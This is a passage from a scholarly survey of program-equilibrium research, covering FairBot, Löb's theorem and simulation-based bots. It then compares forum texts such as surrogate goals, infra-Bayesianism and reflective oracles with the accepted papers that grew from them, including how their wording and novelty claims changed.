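Several such theorems appeared before 2013. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2009) allowed general programs, reduced a player's payoff for the computing time her program used, and proved a broader folk theorem. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet published a folk theorem for commitment devices of any kind in Games and Economic Behavior in 2010. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes published related work on contracts in Econometrica in 2012. A reviewer in 2014 could therefore have dismissed as already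 known any claim that reading source code makes cooperation possible in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, or that it supports a wide range of payoffs.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

An obvious weakness of the earlier work is that CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with an extra space in the code. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of one player who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". These programs follow the same rule but defect against each other because their text differs. To cooperate, the players would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

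Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. At first sight, two FairBots should get stuck, since each has to work out what the other will do, which depends on what the other can prove about it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that they don't. Write P for the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The argument runs as follows:

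1. Suppose a proof of P exists. FairBot looks for exactly this proof, so it finds it and cooperates, which makes P true.
2. Peano arithmetic is strong enough to carry out step 1 itself, so it proves the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists, both copies find it, and both cooperate.

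Step 3 is not trivial because Peano arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Fallenstein and Kumar had to work around the same limit in the HOL paper. Filan suspects that MIRI's interest in this limit got people thinking about Löb's theorem, but he has not confirmed this with the authors.

A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates, so if Peano arithmetic proves nothing false, no opponent can defect against a cooperating FairBot. A player who switches to another program therefore gets 2 if the other player's FairBot still cooperates and at most 1 if it defects.

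Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that the argument does not depend on cooperation being good. A program that defects if it finds a proof that the opponent defects will defect against its copy for the same reason. He also described a simpler program that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". When it faces its copy, both halves of that sentence describe the same event, so the proof is trivial and does not need Löb's theorem. A sceptical reviewer could have asked for a comparison between this program and FairBot. FairBot's cooperation with its copy is still more surprising, because FairBot searches only for a proof that the opponent cooperates.

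### Sorting the old claims from the new

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof, PrudentBot uses Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The assumption is needed because FairBot defects against a program that always defects only because it never finds a proof that the program cooperates, and Peano arithmetic alone cannot rule out that such a proof exists.

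The programs act as follows against five opponents:

| Program | Exact copy | Copy with different spacing | FairBot | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Barasz and colleagues call both programs modal agents, meaning that they choose based on what they can prove about how the opponent acts towards them and towards certain simpler programs. They prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if the opponents provably behave the same way, which is not true of CliqueBot. They also prove that a modal agent needs a second check like PrudentBot's to both cooperate with FairBot and defect against the unconditional cooperator. An agent that considers only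 how the opponent acts towards it cannot tell these two opponents apart, because it can prove that each cooperates with it.

Earlier work already had the setting and the cooperative outcome. The abstract also describes the programs as unexploitable, meaning they never cooperate with a defector, but CliqueBot already had this property. The paper was new in combining it with cooperation between programs that are not identical, and in proving general facts about a whole class of such programs. Its closest competitor was probably the paper by van der Hoek and colleagues, subtitled "a program reasoning approach", and a strict reviewer could have asked for a detailed comparison with it.

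Barasz and colleagues clearly knew the field. They credit the exact-copy program to McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz, and their reference list includes Fortnow, van der Hoek and colleagues, the 2010 commitment paper, and Peters and Szentes. It omits Rubinstein's book, but adding it would have been a small correction. In 2016, one expert complained that MIRI's paper on delayed feedback omitted and misread earlier work, but that complaint would not have applied to Barasz and colleagues' paper.

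The Löb argument has a different history. Barasz and colleagues credit the short proof to Vladimir Slepnev, whose draft was unpublished, and thank LessWrong readers for comments on their own preprint. Anyone who had seen Slepnev's draft already knew the argument, but it was new compared with published work, which is the comparison a referee would normally make.

LaVictoire and colleagues first presented the shortened version at an AAAI 2014 workshop called Multiagent Interaction without Prior Coordination. The topic suited the paper because FairBot's main advantage over CliqueBot is that the players need no prior agreement on the text of their programs. This fit may have made the contribution easy to see, but it is little evidence of how a main-track committee would have judged the same paper.

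### Critch's bounded version

FairBot cannot run on a real computer as Barasz and colleagues define it, because it has to determine whether a proof of any length exists, and no algorithm can always decide that. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) introduced FairBot_k, which searches only proofs up to length k.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs and used it to show that FairBots still cooperate when their limits on proof length are large enough, even if the two limits differ. This is surprising because if one FairBot had to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on, no proof of limited length could contain the whole chain.

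Critch's paper appeared in 2019 in the Journal of Symbolic Logic, where Löb had published his own theorem. Logicians would compare it with Löb's theorem, and a resource-bounded version of that theorem is a contribution even without its application to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch accordingly opened and closed with the game and put the new theorem in between. He also explained what his theorem added to the work of Barasz and colleagues, whose agents were "non-computable". Because the paper went to a logic journal, its novelty depended more on how it compared with earlier logic than with the many folk theorems in game theory.

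### Oesterheld's program

It is hard to prove anything about most real software, so Oesterheld looked for a program that works by running its opponent. If two programs each simply simulated the other and copied its choice, they would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's program, εGroundedFairBot, avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent acts against it and does the same.

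Suppose ε is 0.1 and both players submit the program. Each simulated copy has a 10% chance of cooperating without simulating its opponent, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. The last copy cooperates, and every copy above it makes the same choice. Both players therefore always cooperate and get 2 each.

Now suppose one player submits a program that always defects. Oesterheld's program cooperates with it 10% of the time and defects 90% of the time, so the defector gets 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. She would have got 2 by cooperating. The same calculation works for an opponent who cooperates some of the time:

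| How often the opponent cooperates | How often Oesterheld's program cooperates | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 1.2 |
| Half the time | 55% | 1.6 |
| Always | 100% | 2 |

Switching from constant defection to constant cooperation lowers the opponent's payoff by 1 directly but raises it by 1.8 through the program's response. No opponent can get more than 2, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. This holds as long as ε is at most 0.5, where a constant defector would also get 2.

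Unlike FairBot, the program does slightly worse against a constant defector than it would by always defecting, averaging 0.9 instead of 1. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the program slower. Two copies run a chain of nine simulations on average with ε = 0.1, and 99 with ε = 0.01. Filan called this wasteful. Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the work.

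Oesterheld explains the program by comparing it to tit for tat, the strategy for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The program's unconditional cooperation corresponds to the first round. He generalises this into a method that turns strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for the one-shot game, provided the strategies react only to the opponent's last move. The programs inherit properties of the strategies, such as how far an opponent can exploit them. The cooperative outcome was already decades old, so the paper's claim to novelty rests on the simulation method and the link to repeated games.

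Oesterheld's article appeared in Theory and Decision, online in 2018 and in print in 2019. The same journal had published Howard's article in 1988, so its referees were more likely than most to know the older work. Oesterheld cites Howard, Tennenholtz, van der Hoek and colleagues, and Critch.

Jessica Taylor of MIRI had already described essentially the same program as Oesterheld's in a forum comment. Her version, NicerBot, consulted an idealised oracle about the opponent instead of running a simulation. Oesterheld's article mentions her comment in a footnote, and another commenter may have had the idea even earlier. As with Slepnev's draft, the result was new to the journals but might have been familiar to forum readers.

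### Simulation-based successors

Oesterheld's method fails with three players. Each program must simulate two others, so with ε = 0.1 every call starts 1.8 new calls on average, and the number of running simulations tends to grow without end. Papers at AAAI in 2023 and 2025 both addressed this problem, so they are a good test of how to distinguish one extension from another.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solved it in a paper about private information, where a player may know something about her own situation that the others don't. They build on the commitment games of the 2010 paper and on Oesterheld's programs, and they claim to be the first to study program equilibrium under private information. A reviewer can easily test this kind of claim, because one earlier paper on the subject would refute it.

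*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program stops if the first number is below ε. Otherwise it deletes that number and passes the rest to every simulation it starts. All simulations at a given depth get the same first number, so they stop together. A program can look further back by deleting more numbers, which lets it follow strategies such as grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection.

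These programs can reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows if they share random numbers, but they cannot always do so otherwise. Suppose Alice defects with a small probability and the other two players can deter her only by punishing her at the same time. Each of them simulates Alice with different random numbers, so one may catch her defecting while the other does not, and she may get away with it. Cooper and colleagues derived conditions that any equilibrium of such programs must meet, but the formulas are complicated, and Oesterheld told Filan that some two-player questions were still open.

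A reviewer who knew the 2023 paper could not have accepted "it works with three players" as new, but the folk theorem and the limits on what simulation can achieve would still have been new contributions. Cooper and colleagues likewise described their advance over Oesterheld's paper as reaching a wider range of equilibria.

Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other. The simpler proof-based program looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". This is easy to prove when the opponent is εGroundedFairBot, which either cooperates without simulating the other program or copies its action. The proof-based program therefore cooperates, and so does εGroundedFairBot. Oesterheld described this work to Filan as a note and "not a real paper", which suggests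 that he thought the result fell short of a publishable paper.

Novelty is clearest when earlier authors have said in print that they don't know the answer. In a 2022 paper, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open what happens when DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, plays CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. DupocBot is a more descriptive name for a bounded FairBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved the outcome in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) and checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

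Other recent claims of novelty depend on what counts as prior work. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write the programs, and the introduction presents earlier research as limited to theory, such as analysis of particular hand-written programs. That may be fair to the academic literature, but LessWrong held a tournament around 2014 in which people submitted programs that could read each other's code. Oesterheld recalled that many entries only checked whether the opponent's code contained a certain word, and he thought the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. A reviewer who searched only journals and proceedings would not find the tournament.

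### Credit and names

Later authors disagree on whom to credit with the setting, and most kept the names Barasz and colleagues used for the programs.

| Paper | Credit for the setting or the exact-copy program | Names of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Barasz and colleagues (2014) | McAfee, Howard, Tennenholtz | CliqueBot, FairBot, PrudentBot |
| Critch (2016) | Tennenholtz | IsMeBot (the exact-copy program), FairBot_k |
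| Oesterheld (2018) | Tennenholtz, with Howard in the references | εGroundedFairBot |
| *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) | Tennenholtz | CliqueBot, Löbian FairBot, εGroundedFairBot |
| Duclaux and colleagues (2026) | Tennenholtz | CliqueBot, DupocBot |

The paper with the closest ties to LessWrong gives the fullest credit to the older literature. Critch writes that Tennenholtz was the first to study the game, and Duclaux and colleagues write that he introduced it. A reviewer who knew Howard's work could correct both statements with one citation. The mistake doesn't affect the novelty of their theorems, since neither paper claims to have introduced the setting.

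Duclaux and colleagues refer to "Tennenholtz's CliqueBot", although Tennenholtz gave his program no name, which is a small sign of how far the names have spread. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses the name FairBot in an appendix that goes through the Löb argument.

### A game theorist's objection

No referee reports on these papers appear to be public, so the best documented comment on their contribution is informal. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist at the AAAI poster for his paper with Cooper and Conitzer found it strange that "robustness" had no formal definition as a solution concept. Game theorists usually express such an idea as a stricter kind of equilibrium. Papers on program equilibrium instead prove that their programs form a Nash equilibrium, which is also true of CliqueBot, and then argue in words that the new equilibrium is less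 fragile.

Oesterheld accepted the point and said that "robust program equilibrium", a phrase in the title of his 2018 article, is not a solution concept. The theorem that modal agents treat opponents alike if those opponents provably behave alike partly answers the objection, because this is a precise property that CliqueBot lacks. But it is a property of a program and doesn't determine which equilibria players should expect.

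It also covers only differences in the text of a program, not small differences in behaviour. With ε = 0.1, Oesterheld's program cooperates 95.5% of the time against an opponent who cooperates 95% of the time, while CliqueBot would always defect against that opponent. The milder response seems more sensible, but Oesterheld said that there is no settled answer in game theory to how harshly one should punish a slightly less cooperative opponent.

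Barasz and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they looked for the best possible program. No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that punishes it. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with a program that always defects, so it defects against both FairBot and PrudentBot. They said that such opponents were unlikely to arise naturally, but left open how to define that judgement formally.

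## Comparing the wording of forum texts and accepted papers

Referee reports on most of this literature are not public, so the next best evidence on framing is how the accepted papers differ from what researchers had earlier written for a forum or an institute's website.

### How to compare two texts

The comparison has five steps:

1. Pair an accepted paper with the earlier text it grew from. An acknowledgement or an institute's own history should link the two, since similar ideas can arise separately.
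2. List the terms that the authors kept, replaced or dropped.
3. Compare the reasons that the two texts give for caring about the problem.
4. Check whether the paper cites the earlier text or any other forum post.
5. Count a fixed list of terms in both texts, leaving out titles, acknowledgements and references. The list should include academic terms as well as forum terms.

Comparing a forum text with the accepted paper can show that the wording changed, but not that reviewers demanded the change. The authors may have expected objections, taken advice from a co-author in another field, or proved something more general that needed a new name. Showing that a reviewer was responsible would require the submitted version and the review. Because the comparison includes only accepted papers, it also can't show whether venues rejected drafts that kept the original wording.

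### From surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements

This pair is the best documented. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* appeared in 2017 on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk. Baumann was worried about "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an enormous scale, and particularly about AI systems that carry out threats against each other.

In Baumann's example, Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice therefore changes her own goals in advance, so that she cares even more about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing than about staying alive. Bob now does better to threaten to create the sphere. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he only makes a harmless piece of metal. Baumann called the new goal a surrogate goal. He wanted the change to make threats neither more nor less attractive.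 If threats became more attractive, the change would reward extortion, and if they became less attractive, threateners might punish Alice for making it.

#### The mechanism in the accepted paper

The AAMAS 2021 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer tells a different story. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each can send an army or only its leader, and each can demand the desert or give it up. These are the payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

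| | Army, demand | Army, give up | Leader, demand | Leader, give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, give up | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Leader, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Leader, give up | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The two parliaments leave the decision to representatives, Alice and Bob, whose judgement they trust. A country without an army loses 5 whenever the other has one, so both representatives will raise armies. That leaves the four outcomes in the top left corner. Each representative would like to demand the desert while the other gives it up. If both demand it, there is a war. The parliaments don't know how likely war is.

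They can still improve matters by publicly giving both representatives new instructions. Alice and Bob may now send only leaders, and the parliaments reward them as if a dispute between two leaders cost each side 5. The representatives then face exactly the numbers they would have faced with armies. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that they will play the new game as they would have played the old one, which gives the following results for the countries:

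| What the representatives would have done with armies | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both give up | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse in any row, and both do better in the first. The new instructions are therefore a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, and this one is "safe" because it doesn't depend on how likely each row is, so the parliaments can see that the change is worth making without knowing those probabilities. Suppose each representative would have demanded the desert with an army one time in six, which is an equilibrium of the armed game. War would then have broken out once in 36 games, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.83 to 1.

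The dispute between leaders serves the same purpose as the platinum sphere: the representatives treat it as a disaster, but the countries hardly mind it. Under the new rules, a country gets 1 more by demanding than by giving up, whatever the other does, so each parliament would secretly prefer a representative who always demands. The scheme works only if the representatives act on the substitute payoffs.

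Each parliament must also be sure that the other will follow the plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this with program equilibrium. Each parliament instructs its representative to play the new game if the other side's instruction is analogous, and otherwise to send an army and demand the desert. A country that deviates then gets at most 0.

#### Which words changed

Most ideas in the post have a counterpart in the paper, although some of these matches are a matter of interpretation:

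| Baumann's post | The AAMAS paper |
|---|---|
| Alice changes her own utility function | A player instructs a representative |
| Surrogate goal | Substitute payoffs for the representative |
| Bob carries out his threat | Both sides demand the desert |
| The change should not make threats more or less attractive | Representatives play isomorphic games, which have matching payoffs, in matching ways |
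| Alice must convince Bob that her goals have changed | Instructions are public and binding |
| Schelling point | Focal point |
| Extortion, s-risks, updateless decision theory | No counterpart |

Term counts show how complete the change was. Figures marked "about" come from a hand count and may be off by a few.

| Term, including related forms | Baumann's post | The AAMAS paper |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate goal | About 60 | 0 |
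| Threat | About 100 | 1 |
| AI, artificial intelligence | 10 | 0 |
| Extortion | 7 | 0 |
| Updateless, UDT | 6 | 0 |
| S-risk | 2 | 0 |
| Pareto | 0 | More than 50 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | More than 25 |
| Isomorphic | 0 | 14 |

The paper's one "threat" is in "threat point", a standard term for the worst payoff that the other players can force on someone.

The motivation changed as much as the vocabulary. The AAMAS paper begins with the desert and ends by calling safe Pareto improvements a promising idea for delegating strategic decisions. Its main text never mentions AI, although the conference is about autonomous agents. None of its 21 references is a forum post, but they include the preprint by Barasz and colleagues that introduced FairBot, as well as Critch's bounded version of the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer thank Baumann for comments and the Foundational Research Institute for support,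 but don't cite Baumann's post. As at NeurIPS, the reviewers probably did not see the acknowledgements.

#### What else changed

The translation also removed some difficulties. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had independently proposed a similar idea, thought it failed because an agent with a surrogate goal would have reason to change its goals again, either by adopting a second surrogate to protect the first or by dropping the surrogate to avoid threats against it. Baumann replied that the agent could commit itself to keeping the new goals. He also suggested that an updateless agent could choose the policy of acting as if it had the surrogate, without changing its goals. He thought this might be a cleaner description because it avoided "fuzzy terms" such as "utility function modification".

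Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the problem in another way. The countries keep their own goals, and only their representatives receive substitute goals. The representatives cannot delegate again or make further commitments, so the regress does not start. The NeurIPS paper on similarity-based cooperation made a comparable change by analyzing the choice of whoever sends the agent instead of the agent's own choice. Both changes made it possible to prove theorems without settling a dispute in decision theory.

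The paper also contains results that the post did not have. It proves that a safe Pareto improvement exists exactly when the outcomes of the old game correspond to outcomes of the new one that are at least as good for everyone. It also proves that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every game. If the players can also invent new strategies and define their results, the problem becomes easy. Reviewers at AAMAS could evaluate these theorems with familiar tools, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the new wording on acceptance from the effect of the new mathematics.

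#### The longer version

Oesterheld and Conitzer finished a longer draft in December 2021, and the journal Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems published the article in 2022. The draft still does not use "surrogate goal", but it is somewhat closer to Baumann's subject. One example involves software agents whose goals come from blockchain contracts, and another involves two robots. The draft also discusses players who want a reputation for resisting coercion.

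The robot example brings back a feature of the post that the conference paper had dropped, which is that only one side changes its goals. Each robot works on one of two projects, and they work better on the same one. The first robot can steal from a shared resource, and the second can guard it. By default, the first robot steals and the second one guards. The first robot's owner forbids it to steal, but rewards it as if it were still playing the old game. The second robot sees this and stops guarding. These are the payoffs to the two owners:

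| Projects chosen | By default | After the first owner's change |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose project 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Both choose project 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| First robot on 1, second on 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| First robot on 2, second on 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The second owner doesn't have to change anything, and both owners gain in every case.

The draft also corrects a small error in the AAMAS paper, which claims that both strategies with an army are strictly better than both strategies without one. With a war payoff of −5, this is not quite true, because a country that faces an invasion gets −5 whether it invades too or sends only its leader. The argument still works, since raising an army and giving up the desert is strictly better than either strategy without an army. The draft changes the war payoff to −3, which makes the claim correct, but does not explain the change. Its acknowledgements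 are also fuller, and mention Oesterheld's early work at the Foundational Research Institute and talks at the Future of Humanity Institute and a retreat of the Effective Altruism Foundation.

#### Why the name changed

The only explanation on record comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which writes that "safe Pareto improvements" was intended to be a more general term than "surrogate goal". The center's summary does not quote either author or mention reviewers, but it fits the papers, which include cases that "surrogate goal" would not describe. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Oesterheld and Conitzer count an instruction that leaves both representatives no option but to cooperate as a safe Pareto improvement, although nobody's goals have to change. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies "disarmament", a promise not to take certain actions.

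Later papers suggest that the authors were not trying to hide where the idea came from. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the theory to anyone who has to choose which game other people will play. It cites Baumann's post and a research agenda by Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk. This is probably the TARK 2025 paper whose title was missing from the record of accepted papers. If so, a reviewed paper cited the forum text four years after the AAMAS paper left it out.

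The old term, "surrogate goals", has also come back. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that Conitzer also co-authored, presents surrogate goals as a way to reduce risks from failed bargaining. In its example, an agent cares about preventing money from being burned, so that others threaten to burn money instead of doing something worse. The preprint concerns the particular device that Baumann described, so the older name fits it better. This supports the center's explanation, but a preprint does not show how reviewers would react to the term.

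### From infra-Bayesianism to imprecise bandits

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for AI alignment research. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns one probability to each possible state of the world. An infra-Bayesian agent may use a set of probability distributions, and it chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across that set. Such an agent can act sensibly in a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe fully.

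The theory also applies to Newcomb's problem, with an imagined adversary deciding whether the opaque box is full. The posts add a fictional rule that the agent gets an infinite reward whenever the predictor is wrong, so the adversary never lets that happen. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the adversary must fill it, and the agent gets $1,000,000. If the agent takes both boxes, the adversary must leave the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. Under the worst-case rule, the agent should therefore take one box.

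Kosoy's accepted papers present the same worst-case approach as a problem in machine learning theory. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. Normally each option has a fixed distribution of payoffs, which the learner can estimate by trying that option often enough. In the imprecise version, each option has a set of possible distributions, and an opponent may pick a different one every round. Suppose one machine always pays 5, and the opponent chooses what another pays, anywhere from 2 to 9. The learner cannot predict the second machine's next payoff, however much data it collects, so it should compare the guaranteed payoffs, 5 and 2, and play the first machine. The learner's regret is how far its payoff falls short of the best payoff it could have guaranteed.

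The publication details appear in the bibliography of *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026):

| Year | Kosoy's work | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "Imprecise multi-armed bandits" | Master's thesis, Hebrew University |
| 2025 | "Imprecise multi-armed bandits", now with a subtitle | Journal of Machine Learning Research |
| 2026 | "Ambiguous online learning" | Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) |

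Both venues are among the most respected for this kind of work. The venue of Kosoy and Appel's paper on robust online decision making is unconfirmed.

None of the titles contains "infra-Bayesian". "Imprecise", "ambiguous" and "robust" all have long histories in statistics and economics, where researchers had already studied sets of probabilities and worst-case choice, so a reviewer who had never visited the Alignment Forum would recognise the subject. The journal article also gained a subtitle describing the problem as a game between the learner and an opponent. The subtitle was not in the thesis, and it may or may not have been a response to reviewers. The titles don't show how much of the safety motive remained in the papers.

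Kosoy's adviser, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, may have influenced the text of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). In the acknowledgements, Kosoy thanks him for important advice, "in particular emphasizing the need for examples". The experts who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* for Open Philanthropy had also asked for examples, but Kosoy got the advice from an established machine learning researcher before her work reached a journal. She does not report any advice to avoid forum vocabulary, and she openly thanks MIRI for its support.

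The bibliography that lists Kosoy's papers also cites two of her Alignment Forum posts about the research agenda behind the work. Learning theorists who build on her results are therefore willing to cite the forum.

The earlier list of accepted work omits these papers because it includes only papers about decision theory, and the published versions are about learning under uncertainty. The list's rule allowed for papers rewritten to remove the safety motive, but it can miss papers rewritten to change the subject as well. The count left out Kosoy's success in particular, and so suggested that MIRI's associates had largely stopped publishing this work in selective venues.

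### From reflective oracles to the grain of truth problem

The paper that UAI accepted in 2016 solves a problem from economics. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that two players who play the same game many times, each trying to learn how the other plays, will end up close to a Nash equilibrium if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This means that each player gives some positive probability to what the other really does.

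Beliefs that meet this condition are surprisingly hard to find. Suppose Ann and Bob each show heads or tails, and Ann wins if the coins match. Ann thinks Bob follows a fixed pattern, such as always heads or strict alternation. Her best plan is to watch him, identify the pattern and exploit it, but that plan is not itself a fixed pattern. If Bob has the same beliefs about Ann, he gives her actual plan a probability of zero, and no evidence will make him consider it. If Bob also considers players who watch for patterns, his best plan is to exploit them, and Ann has not considered that plan.

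More powerful reasoners have the same difficulty. If an agent considers every strategy a computer could run, its own best reply is generally not one of them.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015), the earlier text in this pair, contains the tool that solves this. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even when the program can consult the same oracle. This could create a paradox, because a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 more than half the time, and then do the opposite. If the oracle answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if the oracle answers no, it outputs 1, so either answer is wrong.

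The oracle can avoid the paradox by answering at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the answer is neither right nor wrong. *Reflective Oracles* proves that an oracle exists that answers every such question consistently.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) applies this to learning agents. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein consider the set of all strategies that a program with access to a reflective oracle can carry out. They prove that an agent whose beliefs cover this whole set has a best strategy that also belongs to it. Ann and Bob therefore each consider the other's best plan possible. The set can include agents as powerful as the one reasoning about them.

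The vocabulary needed little change between the two texts. Both used "reflective oracle", a term coined by MIRI's researchers, and this did not prevent acceptance at UAI. The 2015 text was already written for game theorists, and its subtitle calls reflective oracles "a foundation for classical game theory". The texts differ more clearly in the problem they address, since the 2015 paper offered a foundation, whose value a reader has to judge, while the 2016 paper answered a question that economists had asked more than twenty years earlier. Reviewers could see the purpose of that result without sharing MIRI's interest in how an AI reasons about its equals.

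This pair is therefore weak evidence about the effect of forum language, since there was hardly any to remove, but better evidence that addressing a well-known open problem helps a paper get accepted. A longer version, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), takes the same approach, mentioning the many impossibility results and presenting its own result as the solution to a long-standing question. It gives more rigorous proofs than the conference paper. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy, which brings the work closer to the questions about self-prediction that originally interested MIRI.

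### Accepted papers that kept the safety motive

Some authors stated their concern about AI openly in published papers. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), which appeared in the main track of IJCAI, deals with people who delegate decisions to machines that then interact, such as two self-driving cars on the same road. The abstract presents the results as useful for designing "more aligned and cooperative AI systems", and the keywords include "Safety and robustness". Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper on safe Pareto improvements, from three years earlier, has a similar setting but left out this purpose.

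The paper is about how to measure control and cooperation, so it is on the edge of decision theory. It mixes "principal" and "agent", which come from economics, with "aligned", which spread through the AI safety community before the rest of the field adopted it. By 2024, IJCAI had a standard keyword for safety, so a reviewer would have had little reason to find the safety motive strange.

Conitzer and Oesterheld's "Foundations of Cooperative AI", which ML Anthology lists at AAAI 2023, is more explicit. It opens by warning that AI systems can interact in unexpected and sometimes disastrous ways, and that the stakes will rise as AI controls more of the world. It then proposes a research programme on the game theory of highly advanced AI agents. Conitzer and Oesterheld also wrote about Aliceland and Bobbesia, so they were evidently willing to state a safety motive at a leading conference. However,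 the motive is a large part of what reviewers have to assess in a research agenda, whereas a paper built around theorems can leave it out without affecting the proofs. The agenda belongs on the earlier list only if proposals count as well as results.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's "Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure", also at AAAI 2023, falls in between. They wrote it at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which is concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems. The abstract is explicitly about computer agents that can see each other's commitments, but the problem it describes is inefficiency caused by private information, and it does not mention catastrophe or suffering. Economists have long used private information to explain why bargaining fails and wars begin, so DiGiovanni and Clifton could describe the center's main worry in terms that game theorists already used.

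The IJCAI and AAAI papers state or clearly imply a concern about how AI systems will behave, but they express it in the language of game theory and don't rely on words such as "acausal" or "updateless". The HOL paper had made a similar compromise in 2015 in its discussion of self-updating software.

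## Comparing the outcome in philosophy journals

Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for decades, so their journals are the most likely to find referees who know the subject well. One of those referees published much of his report on a MIRI paper, and it appears to be the most complete public journal report on this literature.

### A referee's account

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's "Functional Decision Theory" for a journal he does not name. He recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because Yudkowsky and Soares had already revised it once and he still saw serious problems. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his referee reports, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares are well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory has had trouble gaining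 support within it.

Schwarz works on decision theory and thinks some of FDT's advice is "insane". He says this was not why he withheld his approval, since published papers rarely convince him either. He expects a paper to make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one made a significant point, and so considered its subject worth a journal's space, but he thought it failed the other three criteria.

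The version that Yudkowsky and Soares posted online may differ from the one he refereed, so it is an imperfect check on his complaints.

### The argument about FDT's advice

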